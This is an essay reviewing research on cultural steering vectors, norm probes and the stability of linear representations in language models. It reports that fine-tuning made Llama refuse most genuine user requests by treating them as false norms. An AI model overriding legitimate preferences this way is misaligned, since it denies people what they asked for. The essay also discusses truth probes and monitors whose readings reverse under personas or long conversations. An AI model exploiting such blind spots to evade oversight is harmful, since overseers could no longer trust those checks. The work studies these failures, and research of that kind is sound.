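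They ran 4,334 statements about 22 countries through Gemma and Llama models and recorded how active each feature became. Then they calculated each feature's mutual information with the country, which is how much its activity reduces uncertainty about which country a statement describes. A breakfast feature that is equally active for every country scores zero, while an olive oil feature, which was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, scores higher. For each country, they averaged the activity of the most informative features, subtracted the average for the other countries, and used the autoencoder to convert the result into an ordinary steering vector. In most set-ups they added one such vector at every layer, which is a stronger intervention than adding a single vector at one layer.

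Because the features are readable, researchers can inspect what a culture vector contains. Russia's most distinctive features mostly concerned sanctions and international relations, which have little to do with how Russians treat a guest or a boss. The choice of statements also affected which features were selected. About half the statements came from a collection in which every sentence names its country. With those alone, 14% of the selected features in the smaller Gemma came from the first layer, where features mostly detect particular words. Adding statements without country names reduced this to 0.2%.

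In the main test, the models answered 24 creative prompts, such as a request for a recipe or a bedtime story, and two language models compared the answers. In Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country beat an unsteered prompt that began with a line like "I am from Thailand" in 48% of comparisons on faithfulness to the culture and lost in 24%. It won 53% and lost 17% on the rarity of the cultural references. Using the vector and the country's name together beat the name alone in 55% of comparisons on faithfulness and 59% on rarity.

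The method failed for some countries. When the prompt didn't name a country, steering towards Egypt won only 5 of 25 comparisons on faithfulness and lost 11, and the results for Israel were similar. Steering towards Russia won 10 and lost 10. When the prompt named the country, steering won more comparisons than it lost for all three. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that the model needed the name to "anchor" the vector to the right culture, but they don't know why only these countries needed it.

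The win rates probably overstate the benefit. For each country, the researchers used the smallest steering strength at which the steered answers scored higher than the answers with the country named, so part of the advantage comes from how they chose the strength. Answers also score higher for cultural content whether or not anyone wants it. One prompt asks for an explanation of photosynthesis for a five-year-old, and another asks what happened during the *Titanic*. A Thai parent may not want either answer to sound more Thai. Too much cultural content can make an answer inappropriate, as can too little, just as too much politeness can.

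In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) set a harder problem by comparing countries that share a language, so that a model couldn't work out the answer from the language alone. Their questions cover everyday norms and practices in 15 cultural settings, including Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. They compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors they trained in a sparse autoencoder's feature space to make the preferred answer more likely.

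| Gemma 2 2B, country named in the prompt | No vector | Difference of means | Trained sparse vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multiple choice | 26.2% | 42.8% | 44.0% |
| Portuguese, open-ended (out of 10) | 5.79 | 2.64 | 5.92 |
| Arabic, multiple choice | 21.7% | 21.7% | 24.7% |
| Arabic, open-ended (out of 10) | 3.07 | 2.07 | 3.21 |

In Portuguese, the difference-of-means vectors greatly improved the model's choice between ready-made answers but ruined the answers it wrote itself, which a test with only multiple-choice questions would have missed. The trained vectors did not cause this damage, but they barely improved the open-ended answers, and their gain in Arabic was small. Gemini wrote the reference answers, with some later filtering, so the scores measure agreement with another model's descriptions of these countries.

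### Two values that move together

Each vector described so far represents a whole culture. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) instead steered models along two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values and covers matters such as how important God is to someone. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and covers matters such as trust in other people and willingness to sign a petition.

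Models often give bland answers to survey questions, so Dang and colleagues used 600 dilemmas set in families, workplaces and legal situations. In one, a company wants to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. They measured the probability of each answer and placed the model on a map with the two scales as axes. They computed the steering vectors from half the dilemmas, taking the average difference between activations on the two answers, and tested them on the other half. They used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with three or four billion parameters.

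Steering along one axis also moved the models along the other. Dang and colleagues measure this with an entanglement ratio:

E = |movement along the other axis| / |movement along the target axis|

A ratio of 0 would mean perfectly separate control. The average ratio was 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. At a ratio of 0.8, the model's path across the map is 39 degrees off the intended axis.

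People's values on the two axes are also correlated, at 0.47 across countries, and Dang and colleagues suggest that the models mirror this. The correlation is probably too weak to explain all of the entanglement. If both axes were in standard units, a country one unit higher on the first would on average be 0.47 higher on the second, well below the ratios of 0.72 to 0.81. This comparison is rough because the map may use other units, and because the ratio ignores signs, so random drift in either direction also increases it.

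Entanglement also doesn't prove that the two values lack separate directions. Suppose that one vector moves the model by (1, 0.8) and the other by (0.8, 1). If their effects add up, the first vector minus 0.8 times the second moves the model by (0.36, 0), which is along the first axis alone. This movement is almost two thirds smaller than the first vector's movement along that axis. A larger vector might not make up for the loss, because the models' movement levelled off at strengths of about 0.5 to 0.6.

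The effect also depended on the setting of the dilemma. At a strength of 0.2, the self-expression vector moved Qwen 0.15 towards self-expression in workplace dilemmas but 0.22 towards survival in legal ones. Qwen's average shift over all the dilemmas was about −0.001, which hides both effects. Llama moved by a similar amount in all three settings (0.17 to 0.26), but towards survival, which is the wrong direction by the paper's definitions.

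The Qwen results show that a fixed vector's effects can depend on context without being useful. Nothing in the survey suggests that people who value self-expression at work would value it less in legal matters. The effect supports a claim about norms only if it changes with context as people's judgements do.

### Why a country profile helped

Dang and colleagues also combined the vectors with a prompt that used survey answers to describe a typical person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. The next table gives the average distance, across the four countries, between the model's position on the map and the country's real position.

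| Model | No steering | Profile in the prompt | Profile and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Gemma | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

One reason for the improvement is that the profile changes where steering can move the model. The vectors for the two axes moved each model along nearly the same curve, so steering alone could reach little beyond that curve, and four different countries are unlikely to all lie on it. The profile changes the activations to which the vector is added, which also changes the curve. In Qwen, the combination changed both the direction and the length of the curve. In Gemma, it mostly made the curve longer, and Llama barely moved.

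The other reason, which has less to do with culture, is that the comparison was uneven because only the vector could be tuned. For each model and country, the researchers chose the vector strength that brought the model closest to that country's known position on a separate set of dilemmas. The profiles may also contain a mistake. All four describe an unhappy person, including the Danish one, so someone seems to have read the survey's happiness scale backwards.

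The combination wasn't always better, either. For Gemma and Denmark, adding the vector to the profile increased the distance from 1.2 to 1.6. Steering also lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge. With both the profile and the vector, Gemma's accuracy fell from 61% to 54%, while Qwen lost about three points and Llama one.

### From names and values to conduct

A sceptic could object that none of this concerns norms of conduct. About 60% of Veselovsky and colleagues' questions ask which name or city is likely. A model can have learned that Sergey is a common name in Russia but not that an employee there may address an older director by first name and patronymic. Survey values are no closer to norms of conduct, since two people can agree about God and abortion but disagree about whether it is rude to interrupt.

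Dang and colleagues' dilemmas do require a choice of action, and they checked some of them with 65 Vietnamese participants, who also answered the original survey questions. For six of the ten values, people's survey answers were related to their choices in the dilemmas. But the correlation for trust, one of the six, was negative (−0.30), so people who reported more trust in the survey tended to choose the less trusting option. A model whose choices shift along such a scale may therefore not be changing in the way the scale's label implies.

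A defender of culture vectors could reply that a vector only has to bring out local knowledge of any kind. There is some support for this, because the vector from questions about names did exactly as well on the customs benchmark as the vector from all the translated questions. However, both raised the score by less than two percentage points. A more direct test would use the everyday-norms survey to check whether each country's vector moves the model's rating of an act, such as singing on a bus, towards the rating people in that country gave.

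That test would still use national averages, which hide differences within each country, as Khanuja, Bounhar and Dang and their colleagues all acknowledge. Values in the World Values Survey vary with age and social position within a country, as Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*. They represent each country by four prompts, for younger, middle-aged and older people and for the population as a whole, and the model's answers differ across these prompts on about one dilemma in ten. On dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash, their method came closer to people's preferences than activation steering did. Their method works on the scores of the possible answers, not the activations, so the result doesn't show that a better vector would fail.

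If older people in a country expect to be addressed by title and younger people by first name, a vector that averages the two may suit neither group. The right choice also depends on who will read the message, so a vector for Korea should change a message to a senior client differently from one to a friend of the same age. Korean readers would have to judge both messages. The studies of culture vectors vary the country, the language or the setting, but not the person being addressed.

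## What models do when a stated norm contradicts the country

A prompt about another culture often states a norm as well as naming a country. The user may repeat what a colleague said about local manners, or a search tool may add a paragraph from a travel guide, and either could be wrong. The model's answer depends on how it combines the stated norm with what it has learned about the country. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, CultureLens, to study this, and traces both kinds of information through the models' layers.

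### Opening a gift in Indonesia

CultureLens has 9,261 scenarios about 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host of a birthday party a wrapped present, and the question for the model is what the host should do with it. The prompt can add that the party is in Indonesia. It can also add a true norm (people don't open gifts when they receive them) or a contradictory one (people open them immediately). For 3,495 scenarios, it can also include a value, such as the importance of not offending others. The norms come from the Cultural Atlas, a collection of country profiles published by the Australian broadcaster SBS, and a language model turned them into scenarios.

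Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B gave free-form answers. Two other models, which were not shown the extra sentences in the prompt, judged whether each answer matched the documented norm. The judges agreed with human annotators about 86% of the time.

| The prompt adds | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| The country | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| A true norm | 76.0% | 77.4% | 82.4% |
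| The country and a true norm | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| The country and a contradictory norm | 17.6% | 16.2% | 42.9% |

Naming the country raised the share of matching answers by 14 to 23 percentage points. Adding a norm that contradicted the country then lowered the share below what it was with no cultural information. When the models only had to choose between two options, they picked the documented behaviour 29% to 44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

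Naming the country added 13 to 17 points when the stated norm was true. When the norm was false, naming the country subtracted 10.6 points for Llama and 8.6 for Gemma, and made almost no difference for Qwen. The name seems to make any stated norm more credible. Given only the statement that most people point with their chin, Gemma answered that it was a trick question, but its answer agreed with the same statement about Samoa. Given only the country, Llama answered that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden. When the prompt also stated the opposite norm, Llama's answer described declining as impolite there.

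### The country a model assumes

With no country in the prompt, the models' answers matched the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70. To find this default inside the models, Arif and colleagues measured how far naming a country moves the activation at the last token of the prompt:

shift = ‖h_country − h_none‖ / ‖h_none‖

Of the 75 countries, the United States had the smallest average shift in all three models, at 52% to 73% of the average for countries outside the English-speaking group. Countries with larger shifts also gained more from being named, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65.

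The American shift may also be small because American scenarios already sound American, so adding the country's name changes little. Each country's name appeared only with that country's own scenarios, and putting all 75 names into the same scenarios would settle this. The source of the norms may also have widened the gap in the answers, since a guide for English-speaking readers is likely to focus on foreign customs that would surprise them.

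Other evidence for the default avoids both problems. Khanuja and colleagues compared the features active in Gemma 2 9B's creative writing with their profiles of 22 countries. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of the texts were closest to the United States and 26.9% to the United Kingdom. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports the same default in the survey answers of two larger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. With no country in the prompt, both models' answers were closer to American answers than to those from Japan, Iran, India, France or China. The answers of DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese model, were closer to American answers by default (a distance of 52) than when the prompt told it to answer as an average American (98).

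A model may also represent the wrong culture in earlier layers before it represents the right one. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to describe a model's activations in words, layer by layer. For a question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions mentioned Japan at layers 10 to 14 and Korea from layer 18. The model's answer, a pancake called *hotteok*, appeared at layer 22. Less-represented cultures tended to appear later, often after a neighbouring or default culture. However, the decoder may have contributed to this pattern by writing "Japan" when the activation indicated only somewhere in East Asia.

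The models do represent cultural differences beyond a default. When Arif and colleagues averaged the activations for each country, countries whose people gave similar answers in the World Values Survey tended to lie close together, even after they controlled for geography (correlations of 0.23 to 0.44). In Llama, a false norm barely changed the distances between countries, which correlated at 0.96 with the distances measured without it, although more than 80% of the model's answers no longer matched the documented norms. In Qwen, whose answers followed false norms least often, the correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.94 for true norms.

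### Predicting the answer before it begins

Arif and colleagues say a model "resists" when its answer matches the documented norm even though the prompt states a contradictory one. They trained linear probes to predict resistance from the activation just before the answer starts, and measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen case of resistance higher than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

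| Basis for the prediction | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words of the prompt | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Activation with the country but no norm | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Activation with the false norm but no country | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Activation with both | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Conflict between norm and country | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

The researchers kept prompts with the same norm on the same side of the split and ranked the scores within each country, so the probes were not simply recognising familiar norms or easy countries. Their scores barely changed on scenarios that the model got right from the country alone, so the probes were also not just detecting whether the model knew the norm. Most of what they detected was already present when the prompt contained the false norm but not the country.

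The last row of the table comes from a calculation that isolates the interaction between country and norm:

I = h_both − h_country − h_norm + h_none

If the layers only added the effect of the country to the effect of the norm, the interaction term I would be zero. Anything a model does to relate the two must appear in I, much as the product fc captured whether a greeting suited its reader. Arif and colleagues used the average difference in I from true norms to false ones as a direction, and projected each case onto it.

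At its best layer, this direction separated false norms from true ones with an AUROC of 0.69 in Llama, 0.67 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. All three models therefore represent something about whether a norm fits the country. But in Llama and Gemma, this signal was only slightly better than chance at predicting resistance. The signal is a lower bound on what the models represent, since a single direction may miss part of the interaction.

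This still does not give a direction that measures fit from one activation, because computing I takes four versions of the prompt. The benchmark also never pairs a norm with a second country where it would be true. For example, opening a present immediately is wrong in the Indonesian scenario but could be right in another country. If a direction encodes fit, changing only the country should reverse its reading, just as replacing the client with a friend should reverse the reading for "Dear Dr Okafor".

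### Cutting the norm off from the answer

To find where the false norm takes effect, Arif and colleagues prevented every token after the user's message from attending to it, either in all layers or only in a middle band (layers 12 to 15 of 32 in Llama, and 18 to 23 of 48 in Gemma). The percentages are for 400 scenarios per model.

| Treatment of the false norm | Llama: answers that match the documented norm | Gemma: answers that match the documented norm |
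|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Blocked in the middle band | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| Blocked in all layers | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Never stated | 58.8% | 68.0% |

The middle band of layers accounted for 73% of the full effect in Llama and 86% in Gemma. Blocking an equally wide band of later layers changed the results by about two points. In Llama, eight of the band's 128 attention heads (the units that each copy information between tokens) were enough to produce nearly the whole effect, while the best eight in Gemma produced only a fifth of it. Llama's eight heads may not have the same effect for other norms. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that pushed the output towards the prompt and heads that pushed it towards memory switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

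Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so the researchers overwrote the activations at the norm's own tokens. Resistance rose from 47.0% to 76.5% when they did this after layer 24, but only to 54.5% when they did it after layer 36. In all three models, true and false norms took effect at about the same depth, so the models process a norm in much the same way whether or not it fits the country.

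Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm overrides the model's knowledge without removing it. Blocking the norm in every layer raised resistance from 25.5% to 88.9% on scenarios that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone, but only from 7.3% to 13.9% on the others. But no sentence in a prompt can erase knowledge from the weights, and blocking a sentence in every layer is almost the same as deleting it, so the restored answers don't show that the correct custom was present in the activations while the model was writing the wrong one. Showing that would require a probe that recovers the custom itself, such as waiting to open the gift, with the false norm still in place. The more informative finding is that a few layers carry most of the norm's influence.

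### A feature that predicts resistance but hardly changes it

The gap between decoding and use is especially clear in Qwen. Arif and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features, and from layer 34 onwards a single feature predicted whether Qwen resisted a false norm, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87. At layer 34, this feature was active in 89% of the cases where Qwen resisted and 37% of those where it didn't.

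This feature tracks whether Qwen is about to depart from the stated norm, whether or not the norm is true. When the stated norm was true, the feature was active in 65% of the cases where the answer didn't match the norm and 17% of those where it did, so "false norm" would be an inaccurate label.

Forcing the feature on or off while Qwen wrote 200 answers had little effect.

| Intervention | Answers that resisted the false norm |
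|---|---|
| None | 46.2% |
| Feature off | 46.2% |
| Feature on | 49.5% |
| Feature on at three times the strength | 49.5% |
| Random feature on | 46.0% |

The interventions did affect the output, changing the wording of at least 83% of the answers. One explanation is that Qwen's response is already largely determined at these layers, and that many other directions encode it as well as this feature. In Llama and Gemma, no single feature predicted resistance well (0.62 and 0.66 at best). Other interventions on features might still work, since Khanuja and colleagues changed the cultural content of Gemma's writing by combining many features across all layers. Arif and colleagues didn't try adding the conflict direction, which would test more directly whether registering a conflict can make a model resist.

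### Authority counts for more than accuracy

The same false norm affected the models very differently depending on how the prompt presented it. The percentages again show how often the models resisted the norm.

| Presentation of the false norm | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt cites a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| No source, and the norm comes after the country | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
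| The user heard it from someone | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| No source, and the norm comes first | 38.8% | 43.5% | 80.5% |
| The user adds "I am not sure this is right" | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |

Qwen's advantage disappeared once the norm had a respectable source. This matters for systems that add retrieved documents to a prompt, because an error in a document appears authoritative.

Qwen's 91% with a doubted false norm is also higher than the roughly 75% it reached from the country alone, probably because the doubt reveals the answer. If a user doubts that hosts open presents immediately, the obvious alternative is that they wait, and a model can infer this without knowing anything about Indonesia. Resistance is therefore an imperfect measure of cultural knowledge.

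Models also defer to the prompt on matters other than culture. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a lone claim at least 94% of the time when it contradicted a known fact. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) looked for a direction behind such deference. They presented claims such as "the grass is purple" either as definite or as an unverified rumour, then swapped the activations' projections onto an "authority" direction between the two versions at eight layers. Their measure adds the effects of the swap on both versions, as a share of the original gap in behaviour between them, so a complete exchange of behaviour would score 200%. The swap scored 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. The average effect on each version was therefore 15% to 34% of the gap, still far more than random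 directions achieved.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) found a single direction that switches a model between answering simple factual questions from the prompt and from memory. If this works for norms too, moving an activation along that direction towards memory should correct the Indonesian answer. But it would also make the model disregard a prompt that correctly states a norm for a country the model knows little about. The direction would control how much the model relies on the prompt, and would contain no information about gifts or Indonesia.

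This reliance on stated norms is often useful. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write the norms relevant to a situation, then put them in another model's prompt without changing that model's weights. The share of answers that reflected a reference norm rose from 52.4% to 76.8%. A model that discounted stated norms would gain less from having them in its prompt.

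### Training a model to resist

Arif and colleagues then fine-tuned the models. They trained the first version on prompts that named only the country. For the second, they added prompts with values, true norms and false norms, with target answers that corrected the false ones. For Llama, they also trained a third version, adding genuine requests, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. The scores measure how often Llama's answers matched the documented norm or, in the last row, followed the person's request. The rows for the country alone and for the country with a norm cover only countries in the training data, while the other rows also include countries left out of it.

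| The prompt adds | Untuned | Country only | With norms | With norms and requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.1% | 64.6% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| The country | 58.6% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 70.6% |
| The country and a true norm | 93.3% | 99.6% | 86.9% | 90.7% |
| The country and a false norm | 17.3% | 5.7% | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| A false norm but no country | 28.3% | 10.5% | 80.4% | 66.6% |
| The country and a genuine request | 74.9% | 71.9% | 25.6% | 100.0% |

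Teaching Llama more about countries made it even more likely to follow a false norm. Training on false norms reversed this, and worked equally well on eight countries left out of the training data. After this training, the conflict direction separated false norms from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95, up from 0.69. Erasing the false norm changed the model's preference between the two answers only about half as much as before. Arif and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect the conflict and give the stated norm less weight.

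This seems to be only part of the explanation, because the second version rejected 80.4% of false norms even when the prompt named no country. It may have learned how the language model that built the benchmark phrases false norms, or what kinds of custom the Cultural Atlas usually describes. The latter would also explain why fine-tuning improved the answers to prompts with no cultural information. Pairing the same norm with different countries would show how much the model checks the norm against the country.

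The same training made Llama refuse most genuine requests, because it treated one person's preference as a false claim about the country's norms. Adding examples of requests fixed this, though the requests were all sincere and similar in form. The difference between a preference and a false claim matters when people agree to depart from the general custom. For example, a model trained only to correct false norms might keep writing "Dear Dr Okafor" to a client who has asked to use first names.

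## Whether a direction keeps its meaning when the context changes

When a client writes "do call me Ngozi" halfway through an exchange, the greeting that suits her changes. If a direction encodes fit, its reading for "Dear Dr Okafor" should drop from that message on, but the direction should still represent fit. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether directions are stable in this way, mostly with facts and briefly with ethics.

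### A direction for "factual"

A language model wrote yes/no questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true. Generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, should have the same answer in any conversation. Topical questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are conscious experiences), concern the subject of a particular conversation.

Gemma 3 27B read each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers took the activation at that one-word answer. They then fitted a linear probe on 90% of the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Since they supplied the answers, they could also score answers that the model would never have given. They summarise the results as a margin:

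margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the other answer. The margin is positive when factual answers score higher overall and negative when they score lower. Shifting both scores equally doesn't change the margin, but it can move answers across a monitor's fixed threshold. In one of the conversations below, the scores of all the answers drifted towards "non-factual".

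### Opposite day

The first test used a conversation of three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The other two are examples, and in one of them the model says that the Earth is larger than the Sun. Without this conversation, the direction cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to questions that were not used to fit it. The separation was much weaker after the first exchange, and by the end it had reversed, with a negative margin. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversals, though less cleanly.

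Lampinen and colleagues suspect that the probe had found something closer to "the answer the model should give here". Let t be +1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let r be +1 on ordinary days and −1 on opposite day. The product tr is then +1 for whichever answer the context calls for. In ordinary conversations r is always +1, so t and tr are identical and can't be separated using the training data. On opposite day t and tr have opposite signs, and the probe's readings followed tr. Titles and fit are likewise inseparable when every message in the data goes to a client.

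The same vector gives the same words opposite readings when the context changes what is appropriate. This is a failure for a lie detector but close to what one would want for a norm. It is an easy case, though, because the prompt states the rule outright and the rule applies to every question. A model usually has to work out for itself what suits a client.

The researchers refitted the probe, adding opposite-day versions of the generic questions to its training data so that the direction would keep tracking the facts. They used this more robust direction for the longer conversations.

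### Longer conversations

One of these was a published conversation about whether a model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Other models had written both, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part. The margin for generic questions held up fairly well, but the margin for topical questions became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often its answers were factual.

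| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The percentages in the last two rows are consistent with sets of only about 20 questions. The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result because people can dispute the factual answer to a question about a model's consciousness.

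The reversals don't depend on who wrote the conversation, since a version that Gemma wrote itself had a similar effect. They can also happen quickly. In a script where two copies of a model argue over whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers extended the chakra conversation with one exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies, the readings moved much of the way back, but the margin didn't become positive again. The effect also seems to depend on model size, as it was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and barely present in the 4-billion one.

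Stories had much less effect. After Gemma had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, its readings hardly moved. A story about a conscious model named Gemma moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. So the framing of the text matters as well as its content. A direction for norms would also need to respond to framing, because a user who asks for a scene full of insults hasn't agreed to be insulted.

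Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering. They had read the factuality direction from the answer itself, but steering has to happen before the model answers, so they fitted another direction at the preceding token to predict whether the answer would be "Yes". With no conversation in the prompt, adding this second direction pushed the model towards "Yes". It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakra conversation it pushed the model towards "No". A conversation can therefore reverse the effect of a fixed direction, though only one of these two did. The experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the factuality direction when it answers.

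### Three explanations

*Representations in Motion* (2026) places the study in a growing body of work on how models reorganise their representations as context accumulates. The simpler explanation here is that the direction kept its meaning and the activations for answers about chakras moved to its other side. At the end of the conversation, the same vector still correctly sorted answers to generic questions, such as those about sound and vacuums. That is hard to reconcile with a wholesale change in which the direction stood for "factual" at the start of the conversation and something else at the end.

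Lampinen and colleagues prefer a second explanation, that the model had taken on a role and its representations changed to match. This fits both the result with the two arguing copies and the weak effect of stories, where the model is the narrator and not a character. There is also independent evidence that models represent something like a role. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier work that found a dominant direction for how strongly a model is acting as its default assistant.

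However, playing a role doesn't always change a model's representation of truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and probed false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. Prompting made the model identify itself as the character every time but barely changed the statements' truth scores. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, even fine-tuning on 300 answers in character raised the false beliefs' scores by only 0.05, and a more thorough form of character training raised them by 0.12.

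Where the statements appeared probably doesn't explain why Gemma's readings reversed while Llama's barely moved. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly put their statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn. The difference may instead come from the models or from how the role was set up. A conversation in which the model has apparently argued for a claim over several turns may affect the readings more than a description of a character does.

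The third possibility is that the direction never tracked factuality. Many published truth probes have this problem, according to von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave three models short personas, such as a staunch flat-earther, and put a true and a false answer after the same persona prompt. In another test, the true answer disobeyed an instruction and the false one obeyed it, such as "(13)" and "[11]" when the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The scores below are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score near 0 means that the probe consistently preferred the false answer.

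| What the probe learned from | True and false answers after the same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements, plus questions where the prompt demands a false answer | 0.976 | 1.000 |

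The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe, which was built to pass the second test but also did best on the personas, including in Gemma 3 27B, the model in which the topical readings reversed. Its extra questions resemble the opposite-day examples that Lampinen and colleagues added to their training data. A similar remedy therefore worked against a one-line persona but failed against a long conversation. Either the conversation has an effect that the persona doesn't, or the direction that reversed was still tracking something besides truth. Running the newer probe on the chakra conversation would help decide between these explanations.

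A model may have a direction that works in two contexts even if a probe trained in one fails in the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on five kinds of truth, including whether an act is ethical. These probes transferred well among the five kinds but did little better than chance when a model had changed its answer to please the user. A single probe trained on all of these kinds of data did well on each. They conclude that models have both broad and narrow truth directions, and that a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them.

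To predict how well a probe from one domain, w_A, would work on another domain with its own probe, w_B, they used

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √((w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

where Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less remarkable than it looks, since a probe that agrees with a good probe on the same data must also be good. But the ordinary cosine's weaker result is a useful warning. Two norm probes, say one fitted on messages to clients and one on messages to friends, can look different as vectors and still give nearly the same readings.

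### What a reversal would mean for a norm

Suppose a researcher finds a direction and labels it "appropriate". If directions can change their meaning, the label holds only for the kind of context in which the researcher checked it. A monitor that uses the direction would then need new checks as conversations grow longer.

If the readings change with the role the model is playing, the direction might well encode norms, but they would be that character's norms. This is useful when the model drafts a message as a junior employee, but dangerous when a user has coaxed it into playing a bully, because the bully's insults could then score as appropriate.

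If the direction never tracked appropriateness, the problem is in the training examples. Appropriate replies usually do what the prompt asks, so the probe may have learned to detect that instead. The examples would have to include prompts where the appropriate reply is not the one requested, such as a prompt that asks for a rude reply to a grieving customer.

A reversal is harder to interpret for norms than for facts, because a norm can change during a conversation. The facts about chakras didn't change, so the reversed reading was wrong. But if a user and a model have teased each other for twenty messages, "useless idiot" may have become acceptable between them, and a reversal could mean that the direction is tracking the norm correctly. To check this, researchers would need people's judgements of the same remark at several points in the conversation. They would also need generic items whose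 status shouldn't change, such as mocking a stranger's bereavement.

No test yet shows whether a direction for social norms keeps its meaning when the social context changes. The ethics direction reversed only in the opposite-day setting, and only when it was fitted without opposite-day examples. The tests on longer conversations covered only factuality.

### How often steering vectors backfire

Steering vectors can have opposite effects even on questions of the same type, with no conversation in between. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure this widely. They used 40 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality, and computed a difference-of-means vector for each from the activations at the answer. For every question, they measured

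m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where the logits are the model's scores for the answer that shows the behaviour and the one that doesn't, before it converts them into probabilities. Steering should raise m. In several sets it lowered m for almost half of the questions.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. The researchers had balanced the data so that the desired answer was "A" as often as "B", but the vectors still worked better for one letter than the other, and which letter worked better differed from set to set. Vectors usually still worked when the prompt changed, but less well, and they carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

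Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B, using 250 examples to compute each vector and 500 to test it. On about a third of the test questions, the vector lowered m instead of raising it. This share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50%, no better than chance, for the least reliable. These figures count any drop in m, however small, so the model's actual answer changed less often.

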